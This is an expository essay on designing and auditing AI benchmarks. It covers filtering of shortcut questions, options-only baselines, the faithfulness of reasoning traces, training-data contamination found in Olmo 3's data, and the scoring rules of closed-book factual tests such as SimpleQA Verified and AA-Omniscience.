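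A test without images can't show whether a model is using patterns in the questions or knowledge from pretraining, as MMMU illustrates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing a picture, its highest score without images on any benchmark that Brown and colleagues tested. But training Qwen2-7B on some of the questions didn't help it at all with the rest, so there can't have been many simple patterns to learn. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from pretraining. Such knowledge is a problem in a visual benchmark because it lets a model answer without looking at the picture, but it is what the designers of a world-knowledge benchmark want to measure. They therefore have even more reason to distinguish it from patterns in the questions.

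If the testers count right answers instead of averaging probabilities, Δ for MMMU becomes +5.4. Training also gets a model used to the question format, which could raise the held-out score without any shortcut. The MMStar results suggest that this effect is fairly small, since Qwen2-7B began at about the same level on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions but gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. A model could also use what it learned from training questions about a room to answer held-out questions about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions in one part, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. A small Δ doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

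They then tried removing the suspicious questions. A good filter should lower a model's score without images more than its score with them. They tested this on a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Filters written by hand for each question type | 54% | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
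| Automatic removal within each question type | 54% | | | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal | 54% | | | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automatic removal, ranked within each answer format | 19.5% | | | 12.4 |

Random removal is an important control, since any smaller set of questions could give a somewhat different gap. The handwritten filters did clearly better than random removal, automatic removal within question types did better by a smaller margin, and the milder automatic version had no measurable effect. On MMMU, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions with the largest gains from training. The gap for another model moved from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. We would expect this, since the audit had found little to remove in MMMU.

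The benefit on VSI-Bench also varies between models. Only two of the seven models that Brown and colleagues compared had a much larger gap on the hand-filtered version than on the original. Those two had scored highest on the original without video.

### What filtering can distort

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting questions current models fail on is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. One of their concerns is that it rewards models for being different from the model used to select the questions, even if they are no better. Suppose two models each get 80% of the candidate questions right and make their mistakes independently. If the designers keep only the questions that the first model missed, it will score 0% and the second model 80%.

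In practice, the effect on rankings has been milder. HellaSwag was filtered with BERT, yet BERT still scored highest of the models tested at release, and RoBERTa stayed ahead on the version of SNLI that it had helped to filter. But the gaps between models changed a lot. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full SNLI, by 9.6 after filtering with BERT and by 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. The size of a lead on a filtered benchmark is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which model did the filtering.

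Bowman and Dahl also point out that a filter tends to remove questions that test skills its model already has, so the benchmark can't detect when a later model lacks those skills. In VSI-Bench, the handwritten filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore published the filtered set as a separate benchmark, not as a replacement. This skew could be serious for a test of world knowledge. If the filter model can answer questions about everyday facts, such as that fire is hot and ice is slippery, the filter is likely to remove those questions, and the score on the rest will understate how much everyday knowledge a system has.

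Filtering can also remove valid questions because they are easy. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with RoBERTa, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may have removed genuinely easy items. Wrong labels could also have contributed to the fall. If an item has the wrong label, a good classifier will usually seem to get it wrong, so the filter will tend to keep it. For example, if 2% of 100,000 items are mislabelled and a filter keeps all of them in a final set of 20,000, their share rises to 10%. But in an experiment with artificial data, AFLite removed most of the points whose labels Le Bras and colleagues had deliberately flipped.

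WinoGrande's sentences were written in pairs with opposite answers as a safeguard against shortcuts, but filtering weakened this safeguard. The filter, AFLite, scored each sentence separately and often removed only one of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. Scoring and removing sentences in pairs would have avoided the problem.

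Different filters can also select different questions for removal. Besides the language model, Brown and colleagues used a random forest, a simpler classifier, with hand-chosen features such as the average size of an object in the other questions. The language model's list had 200 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions and the random forest's had 1,000, but only 68 questions were on both. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. The two methods ranked questions differently, which may partly explain the small overlap. Still, a question's presence on such a list is weak evidence that it is flawed.

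Designers of knowledge benchmarks could reduce some of this damage by ranking questions by how much training on the other questions improves the model's answers, as Brown and colleagues did for MMMU, instead of by how well the trained model answers them. This would keep questions that the model could already answer before training. Designers could also repair a flagged question instead of deleting it, for example by changing its wrong options or adding similar questions with different answers.

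Bowman and Dahl would rather prevent artifacts than filter them out. They suggest that experts add test questions to fill gaps or correct artifacts in what crowdworkers have written. They also recommend small interventions during writing, such as paying writers bonuses for avoiding overused words, as was done for OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset.

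## Does answering without the question prove that a model used a shortcut?

Researchers often check for shortcuts in a multiple-choice benchmark by withholding the question and having a model choose from the options alone. A score above chance does not by itself show that the benchmark is flawed, or that models exploit the flaw when they also get the question, though researchers often conclude both. The model may pick the right option because it has learned which statements are true, and a model that could answer without the question may still use the question when it is given.

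### How much the options give away

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, with a few worked examples in the prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer would. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where a Llama 2 model got 58.5% right.

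They then tested whether memory explained the results by giving the models the question with all four options replaced by the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores barely rose above the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, the models also did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options and not just recognising suspicious words.

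Training a model on the options reveals more than prompting it does. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to choose the right answer without the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training split if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test set and scored it on the other half. The last column of the table corrects for guessing by estimating the share of questions answered without luck as (s − g) / (1 − g), where s is the score and g is the guessing rate.

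| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after training | Estimated share without luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects, with pictures) | 10 | 51 | 46 |

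On MMMU-Pro, the model had neither the picture nor the question. Changing a benchmark to remove clues from its answers may work for prompted models but not for trained ones. Chizhov and colleagues selected GoldenSwag's questions from HellaSwag partly to make the endings less revealing. Given only the endings, prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher.

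Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU questions. The trained model beat guessing by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 on MMLU. It also got 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

Chandak and colleagues call it a shortcut when a model answers correctly without the question, but some of these answers may come from knowledge, as with GPT-4o's answers to MMMU questions without the pictures. Qwen3-4B got 23% of MMLU-Pro right from the options alone before any training, so only 18 of the 31 points it scored above guessing after training came from the training.

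### When the options test knowledge

A knowledgeable reader can judge some options without the question. One question on the Ukrainian judges' exam that Ovcharov studied is what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code will recognise the first phrase.

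Ovcharov tried to filter such questions out of the exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of the 11,990 questions eight times from the options alone, in random orders, and the filter kept 8,128 that Haiku usually got wrong. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most of the other models did little better than their preferences for certain positions would predict. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.2%, but it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions.

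Ovcharov found no evidence that the strong models were recalling the published exam. The models may instead be recognising which options state real law. That would be a flaw in a test of applying the law to a question, but less of a flaw in a test of knowing the law. The format of the options also affects whether models can answer without the question. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, models did no better than chance without it, because options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question.

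A model can also infer the question from the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without written reasoning before the answer. All 12 scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved scores in 25 of 36 cases when the models saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw only the options.

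To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before answering) from three models on ARC, half of them ending in a right answer. They contained five strategies:

| Strategy | Example from a trace, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Use a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number, so it is probably right |
| Recall a fact | living things need energy to survive, so that option is true |
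| Eliminate false options | rabbits don't eat mice |
| Notice a pattern | three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Infer the question | it must be about how to get reliable results |

Of these strategies, only using a shallow cue clearly bypasses what the question tests. Noticing a pattern may or may not bypass it. Seeing that three resources are non-renewable takes some knowledge, but picking the fourth because it is different does not answer the question. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer as traces without one, after controlling for the other strategies. On MMLU, no strategy significantly predicted success or failure.

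In traces where a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU when it chose the right option, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, because reconstructing a question takes skill and knowledge.

### Can reasoning traces show how a model chose?

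These percentages would look much the same if the models chose an answer first and made up the question afterwards. Suppose the question is which object attracts iron, and the options are a magnet, a wooden spoon, a glass marble and a plastic cup. A model that picks the magnet because it seems the odd one out can easily guess that the question was about attracting iron. A model that picks the spoon will guess a different question, and both its question and its answer will be wrong. So guessed questions would match the real ones more often when the answer is right, whether or not the model used the guess to find the answer.

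Balepur and colleagues checked the reasoning traces in three ways. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 correctly inferred a model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered 42 questions in obvious ways, such as duplicating the right option or replacing an option with "banana", the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer.

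The checks make it unlikely that the traces are unrelated to the answers, but they don't rule out the magnet problem. A trace that argues for an option reveals which option the model chose, even if the argument played no part in the choice. A model may mention a banana among scientific purposes without mentioning that it prefers long options. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence", which seems right.

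Changing the answer options is a better test, and the researchers give one example. In an ARC question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning in its trace that it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle. This result supports the explanation in the trace, but one example can't show how often traces are this accurate. Designers could repeat the procedure on many questions to find out.

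### Counting only the suspicious successes

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether models could have inferred the missing question. It takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counts a question as having a shortcut only if the models answer it correctly from the options and their guess at the question does not match the real one. The toolkit also searches the web for copies of each question and looks for 19 kinds of writing error, such as unclear wording and implausible wrong options.

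The second condition lowers the rate on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The table gives the share of questions that have a shortcut by this definition. It also gives the average accuracy of ten models, when shown the full question, on questions with a shortcut and on those without.

| Benchmark | Questions with a shortcut | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 31% | 74% | 79% |
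| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 23% | 80% | 80% |
| MMLU | 12% | 76% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA | 6% | 60% | 78% |

On average over the 12 benchmarks, models did slightly worse on questions with these shortcuts (73%) than on the others (77%). If they were exploiting the shortcuts, we might expect them to do better on those questions. Removing the questions with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Writing errors mattered more. Accuracy averaged 75% on questions with at least two errors and 84% on the others, and removing the faulty questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing questions at random did.

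This is good evidence that these shortcuts don't decide which of the ten models ranks highest, but weaker evidence that they don't raise scores. A question whose answer the models can't guess from the options may well be unusual or badly written, and therefore hard. A shortcut could add several points on such questions and still leave the score below average. When Balepur and colleagues instead removed every question that models could answer from the options, average accuracy fell, but that doesn't prove much either, because many of the removed questions are probably just easy.

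The definition can miss shortcuts. A model might choose an option by a cue and then guess the question correctly, as with the magnet, and the toolkit would not flag the question. The definition can also count knowledge as a shortcut, when a model recognises a true statement but doesn't guess what the question asked about it. Lucky guesses can count as shortcuts too. The vote reduces their number, but models often make the same guess. In Ovcharov's study, ten of twelve models chose the same option as Haiku on 42 to 53% of the questions, where independent guessing would give 25%.

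People agreed with most of the toolkit's shortcut labels (82% for its best model), but they were using the toolkit's definition of a shortcut. Their agreement shows that a program can compare two questions, not that a mismatch means a model used a shortcut.

### Do models use the cues when they have the question?

A model does not necessarily use a cue just because it could. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with SNLI, where classifiers can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. They chose 300 test items that a simple model, such as one without the premise, had got right. They then rewrote each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis as it was. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise places her in a lush green field,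 and the new one places her in the Sahara.

A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get nearly all of these items wrong. RoBERTa, trained on both sentences of the ordinary SNLI items, got about 73% right, but only 42% when the correct answer changed from "might be true" to "definitely true". So RoBERTa used the premise most of the time, although the cues probably still misled it on some items.

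Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, did something similar for question answering without writing new questions. They searched six commonsense and science benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was close to a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct for each. A model that ignores the questions can therefore do no better than chance.

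They compared 12 models on the 820 questions this produced and on the original ones. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of examples in the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. No model owed its high rank mainly to the options. But the ranking would also stay the same if every model gained a similar amount from them. Comparing the scores wouldn't show whether they did, because the original questions had up to eight options and the new ones had two.

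### Comparing answers with and without options

Removing the options shows how much they help when a model has the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks in this way. They define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with k options and A_FT is accuracy when the model writes its own answer. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest should score 70%. If it scores 80%, E is 10 points.

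Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than their free-text answers would predict. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-text answers. The options clearly help models that can reason about them, but not only through shortcuts. A person who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise Canberra in a list, or know enough about Sydney and Melbourne to rule them out. Using this partial knowledge counts as exploitation under E.

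Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much eliminating wrong options helps models by making elimination harder. They pooled the options from several questions about the same text or topic, and the model had to match each question to an answer from the combined list. On QuALITY, a reading benchmark, five questions shared 20 options. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini lost about one percentage point.

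When Eltahir and colleagues filled the longer list with answers to unrelated questions instead of plausible wrong options, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in the usual format, so the list's length was not itself the problem. Weaker models seem to depend more on ruling out options, while the strongest mostly recognise the right one. This looks different from Raman and colleagues' finding about large models, but Eltahir and colleagues had turned extended reasoning off or down as far as they could, so their models had less chance to reason about the options.

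Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the answer options. In their method, answer matching, a model writes its own answer and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well several grading methods agreed with a reliable rule-based check, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small grading model, a large model that judged answers without a reference scored 0.72, and multiple choice scored 0.26. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, recent models used as graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

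Without the options, scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model got 60%. The drop doesn't measure shortcuts. By the calculation above, a model that knows 60% of the answers would get another 10 points by guessing among four options, about half of the drop. Some of the rest must come from models recognising answers they couldn't produce.

Free-form answers also suit only some questions. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options ("Which of these is a mammal?"), and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions. Those they kept lean towards science and mathematics. For everyday knowledge, where many answers can be reasonable, a designer would have to write more specific questions or list several acceptable answers.

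### When the test finds nothing

It is also a mistake to conclude, as designers sometimes do, that a benchmark is free of shortcuts because a model fails when it sees only the answer options. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding code words to SNLI. Each premise got one code word and each hypothesis another, and only the combination revealed the label. For instance, A with B meant "definitely true", but A with F meant a contradiction. A model that sees both sentences can therefore score 100% without understanding either, even though the code is useless to a model that sees only one.

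Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real data. BERT got 70.1% of SNLI's labels right from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. With that one extra word, it solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole premise. For example, given the word "camera", BERT correctly decided that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the premise, in which a boy smiles at the camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word "camera" doesn't contradict anything. But the association reflects a real habit, since people usually smile for photographs.

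The same thing could happen in a test of everyday knowledge. Suppose a benchmark contains these questions:

| Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you use to eat soup? | a spoon / a fork with long thin prongs | a spoon |
| Which would you not use to eat soup? | a spoon / a fork with long thin prongs | a fork with long thin prongs |
| Which would keep you warm in snow? | a coat / a thin cotton summer shirt | a coat |
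| Which would not keep you warm in snow? | a coat / a thin cotton summer shirt | a thin cotton summer shirt |

The options alone don't help even a model that knows all about cutlery, because each option is right once. The question alone doesn't help either if the options are in random order. But the writer described the unsuitable things in more detail to make sure they were unsuitable, so a system can get every question right by choosing the longer option if the question contains "not" and the shorter one otherwise. If the same writer produced the training split, a system could learn this rule there without learning anything about soup or snow. Balanced pairs like these work very well against options-only guessing, but they don't prevent a system from using this rule.

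A designer who suspects the rule can easily test it. One way is to add a question that breaks it, such as which of the two you would use to pick up a piece of steak. Another is to change the cue and keep the answer, by offering "a deep round metal spoon" and "a fork" for the soup. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this second method to models that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves a cue but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a model that depends on a cue may do badly without it, even if it doesn't follow the cue to its new place.

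Tests like these give direct evidence about what a model does with the whole question, but only for cues that somebody has thought of. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the shortcuts a model might use.

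## What can a test set show once models have trained on much of the web?

Changing a question can show how a model uses the wording, but not whether the question was in the model's training data. Keeping a benchmark's splits apart no longer ensures that the test questions are new to a model, because language models also train on web pages, books, program code and text from other models. Any of these can contain test questions, word for word or reworded. Outsiders usually can't search this data, because most developers don't publish it.

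### A search of one model's training data

The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, published its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for problems from four coding and reasoning benchmarks. They looked for exact copies and for semantic duplicates, their term for training texts that look different from a test problem but teach a model enough to solve it. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

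For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions, the search had three steps:

1. The researchers took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and measured the cosine similarity of each piece to each test problem.
2. For each problem, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of each of five training datasets.
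3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it had flagged.

They found duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining text and the first judge missed many duplicates of one type. But false alarms also raise the share of problems counted as having a duplicate. Checked against human labels, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. Even if the second judge cut that to 0.5%, a problem with no duplicates would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm among 100 candidates. The MBPP result is safe, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because the closest match was a duplicate for only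 28% of the problems.

Developers usually try to prevent contamination by deleting training texts that share a run of words or characters with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters on the duplicates they had found. The best, OpenAI's 50-character matching rule for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All seven together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which had probably removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch, so the filters may do better on raw text. But a filter that compares strings is unlikely to detect the same exercise with a different solution.

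Filtering can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic's test set were in Olmo 3's training data word for word. Olmo 3's developers had reported the model's score on that benchmark, and have since fixed the error.

### What reworded problems do to a score

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

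| Benchmark and training material | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), no extra training | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworded versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR, similar texts that are not duplicates | | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP, no extra training | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
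| MBPP, reworded versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points both on the problems it had trained on and on those it hadn't, so it must have learned how to solve such problems, not just remembered answers. When it trained on exact copies of half the MBPP problems, it gained 17 points on that half and only two on the other, which looks more like memorization.

Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean a gain that extends to a benchmark's unseen problems but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this limit is fairly thin. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark related to MuSR, where guessing would get about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. The reworded MBPP problems did raise the score on a related benchmark, by almost 12 points.

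They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. Of MBPP's closest 0.1% of matches, 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. At this rate, a training set of 10,000 would contain 500 reworded versions of 125 MuSR problems, four for each. The researchers therefore replaced 500 ordinary examples with reworded problems and trained three small models. After ten passes over the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen MuSR problems than models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, no difference had appeared after five passes, and part of the final gap arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57% to 51%.

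The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that programmers write similar functions all the time. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the training data, so for MuSR the experiment shows what would happen if its stories were as common as simple Python exercises.

### Seen facts and seen questions

None of these benchmarks tests knowledge of facts, and a knowledge test would probably behave differently. Learning to solve one MuSR story helps a model solve the next, and train-before-test could equalize that advantage across models. But learning when one painter was born doesn't help a model answer when another was born. We therefore expect contamination of a knowledge test to raise scores mainly on questions the model has seen, as overlap did for BART.

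A reasoning problem should be new to the model, but a knowledge test should cover facts the model has already met, since nobody can know Ellen Terry's year of birth without having come across it. The model should not, however, have met the test question together with its answer. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), every answer in FACTS Parametric, a closed-book benchmark from Google, must have support in Wikipedia, so that models have probably met it in training. If a model then gets the answer wrong, it has more likely failed to recall the fact than never seen it.

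Reworded duplicates are hard to define for questions that test simple recall. Suppose a test question asks who Ellen Terry's first husband was, and a biography in the training data says that she married the painter George Frederic Watts. Learning that sentence is enough to answer the question, so the sentence could count as a reworded duplicate. But a filter that removed all such sentences would remove the knowledge that the question tests.

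A quiz page that gives a test question and its answer also teaches the fact, but it makes the test questions unrepresentative of other facts. A training split causes the same problem when it teaches the tested facts. Suppose a model knows half of all facts of a certain kind, but has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it knows 60% of the other facts.

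Designers can make a memorised question less useful by asking about the same facts in other ways. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "In 1864 the painter George Frederic Watts married the actress Ellen Terry". The fourth question below is a reworded question from SimpleQA Verified, a current benchmark.

| Question | Answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the painter George Frederic Watts marry in 1864? | Ellen Terry | the sentence, continued in its original order |
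| Which actress became G. F. Watts's wife in 1864? | Ellen Terry | the same fact in different words |
| Which painter was Ellen Terry's first husband? | G. F. Watts | the link in the opposite direction, and that this was her first marriage |
| How much older was G. F. Watts than Ellen Terry, whom he married first? | 30 years | both years of birth (1817 and 1847) and a subtraction |
| How many years before the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was Ellen Terry born? | 49 | two years of birth (1847 and 1896) that probably no text has compared |

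A model that has stored the sentence only as a string of words can answer the first question but may fail the others. Answering the reversed question is better evidence that the model has a usable fact, but it isn't proof, because a biography of Terry would state the marriage from her side. The model may even recall the age gap, since biographers tend to mention a 30-year difference. The last question is the hardest to answer from a single remembered sentence, because Terry and Racim are unconnected.

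A designer could generate many questions like the last one and compare a model's score on them with its score on the single-fact questions. A model that gets 80% of individual birth years right should get about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs right, if its errors on the two years are independent and it subtracts correctly. A score of 30% would suggest that it often can't use the facts it has stored, or that it had memorised the single-fact questions.

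SimpleQA Verified has few combined questions. A classifier labelled 7.3% of them as needing several steps and 3.7% as needing reasoning, and nearly all the rest ask for a single fact. Other new tests vary the wording. iClarified's *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. AA-Symmetry, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's choice holds when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. Consistency alone doesn't show knowledge, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

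### How two current tests choose their questions

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience are closed-book tests without a training split. Models have to write short answers, so there are no options to choose from or eliminate.

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Haas, Yona and colleagues describe how they reduced the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025).

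| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions, first by meaning and then by shared words | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions whose sources conflict, and correct others | 1,073 |
| Keep the hardest | 1,000 |

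The original benchmark had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded, which is too many for a representative sample of world knowledge. Removing questions from restricted sites also has a benefit that Haas and colleagues don't discuss. Many of the questions concern facts that only a few websites mention. If a developer had respected those sites' restrictions, its model's training data might not have included the fact, and a wrong answer would not show whether the model can recall what it was trained on.

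When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This can put those models and their close relatives at a disadvantage. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the original, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed. The effect is small, but large enough to matter when comparing models with similar scores.

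For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis had an agent built on GPT-5 generate 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. The agent also revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because knowing the date would not show knowledge of Python.

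Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. They acknowledge that using only GPT-5 to write the questions could favour OpenAI's models, and that many sources come from English-speaking countries. They published 10% of the questions and kept the rest private.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October. This version drops the previously published questions and those that had become too easy, revises faulty ones and adds new ones. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists this version as private, with 3,000 questions.

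Both benchmarks deliberately test rare or specialised facts, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model knows 60% of what people generally know. The score is also weak evidence about commonsense knowledge, such as what happens to a full glass bottle in a freezer.

### What a wrong guess costs

In a closed-book test, a model can decline to answer, and the scoring rule determines whether it should. SimpleQA Verified's official score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the right answers among all questions, and the right answers among the questions the model attempted. If A is the first share and t is the share of questions attempted, the second is A/t, and the score simplifies to

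F1 = 2A / (1 + t)

Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of the full set correctly, so its F1 was 2 × 19.2 / 1.355 = 28.3%. One more guess raises F1, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led in 2025 with an F1 of 55.6%, any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right would raise the score on average.

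AA-Omniscience has a harsher penalty. With c right answers, p partly right ones, i wrong ones and a questions declined, the net score is

100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A guess raises a model's expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a fully right one. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, one of the two highest figures, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 0.81 × 61 = 49% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of about 39 − 49 = −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

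Models have improved a great deal since the launch, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. By early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version is harder for most models, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Carbon's hallucination rate was only 11%. The remaining figures come from the formulas and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

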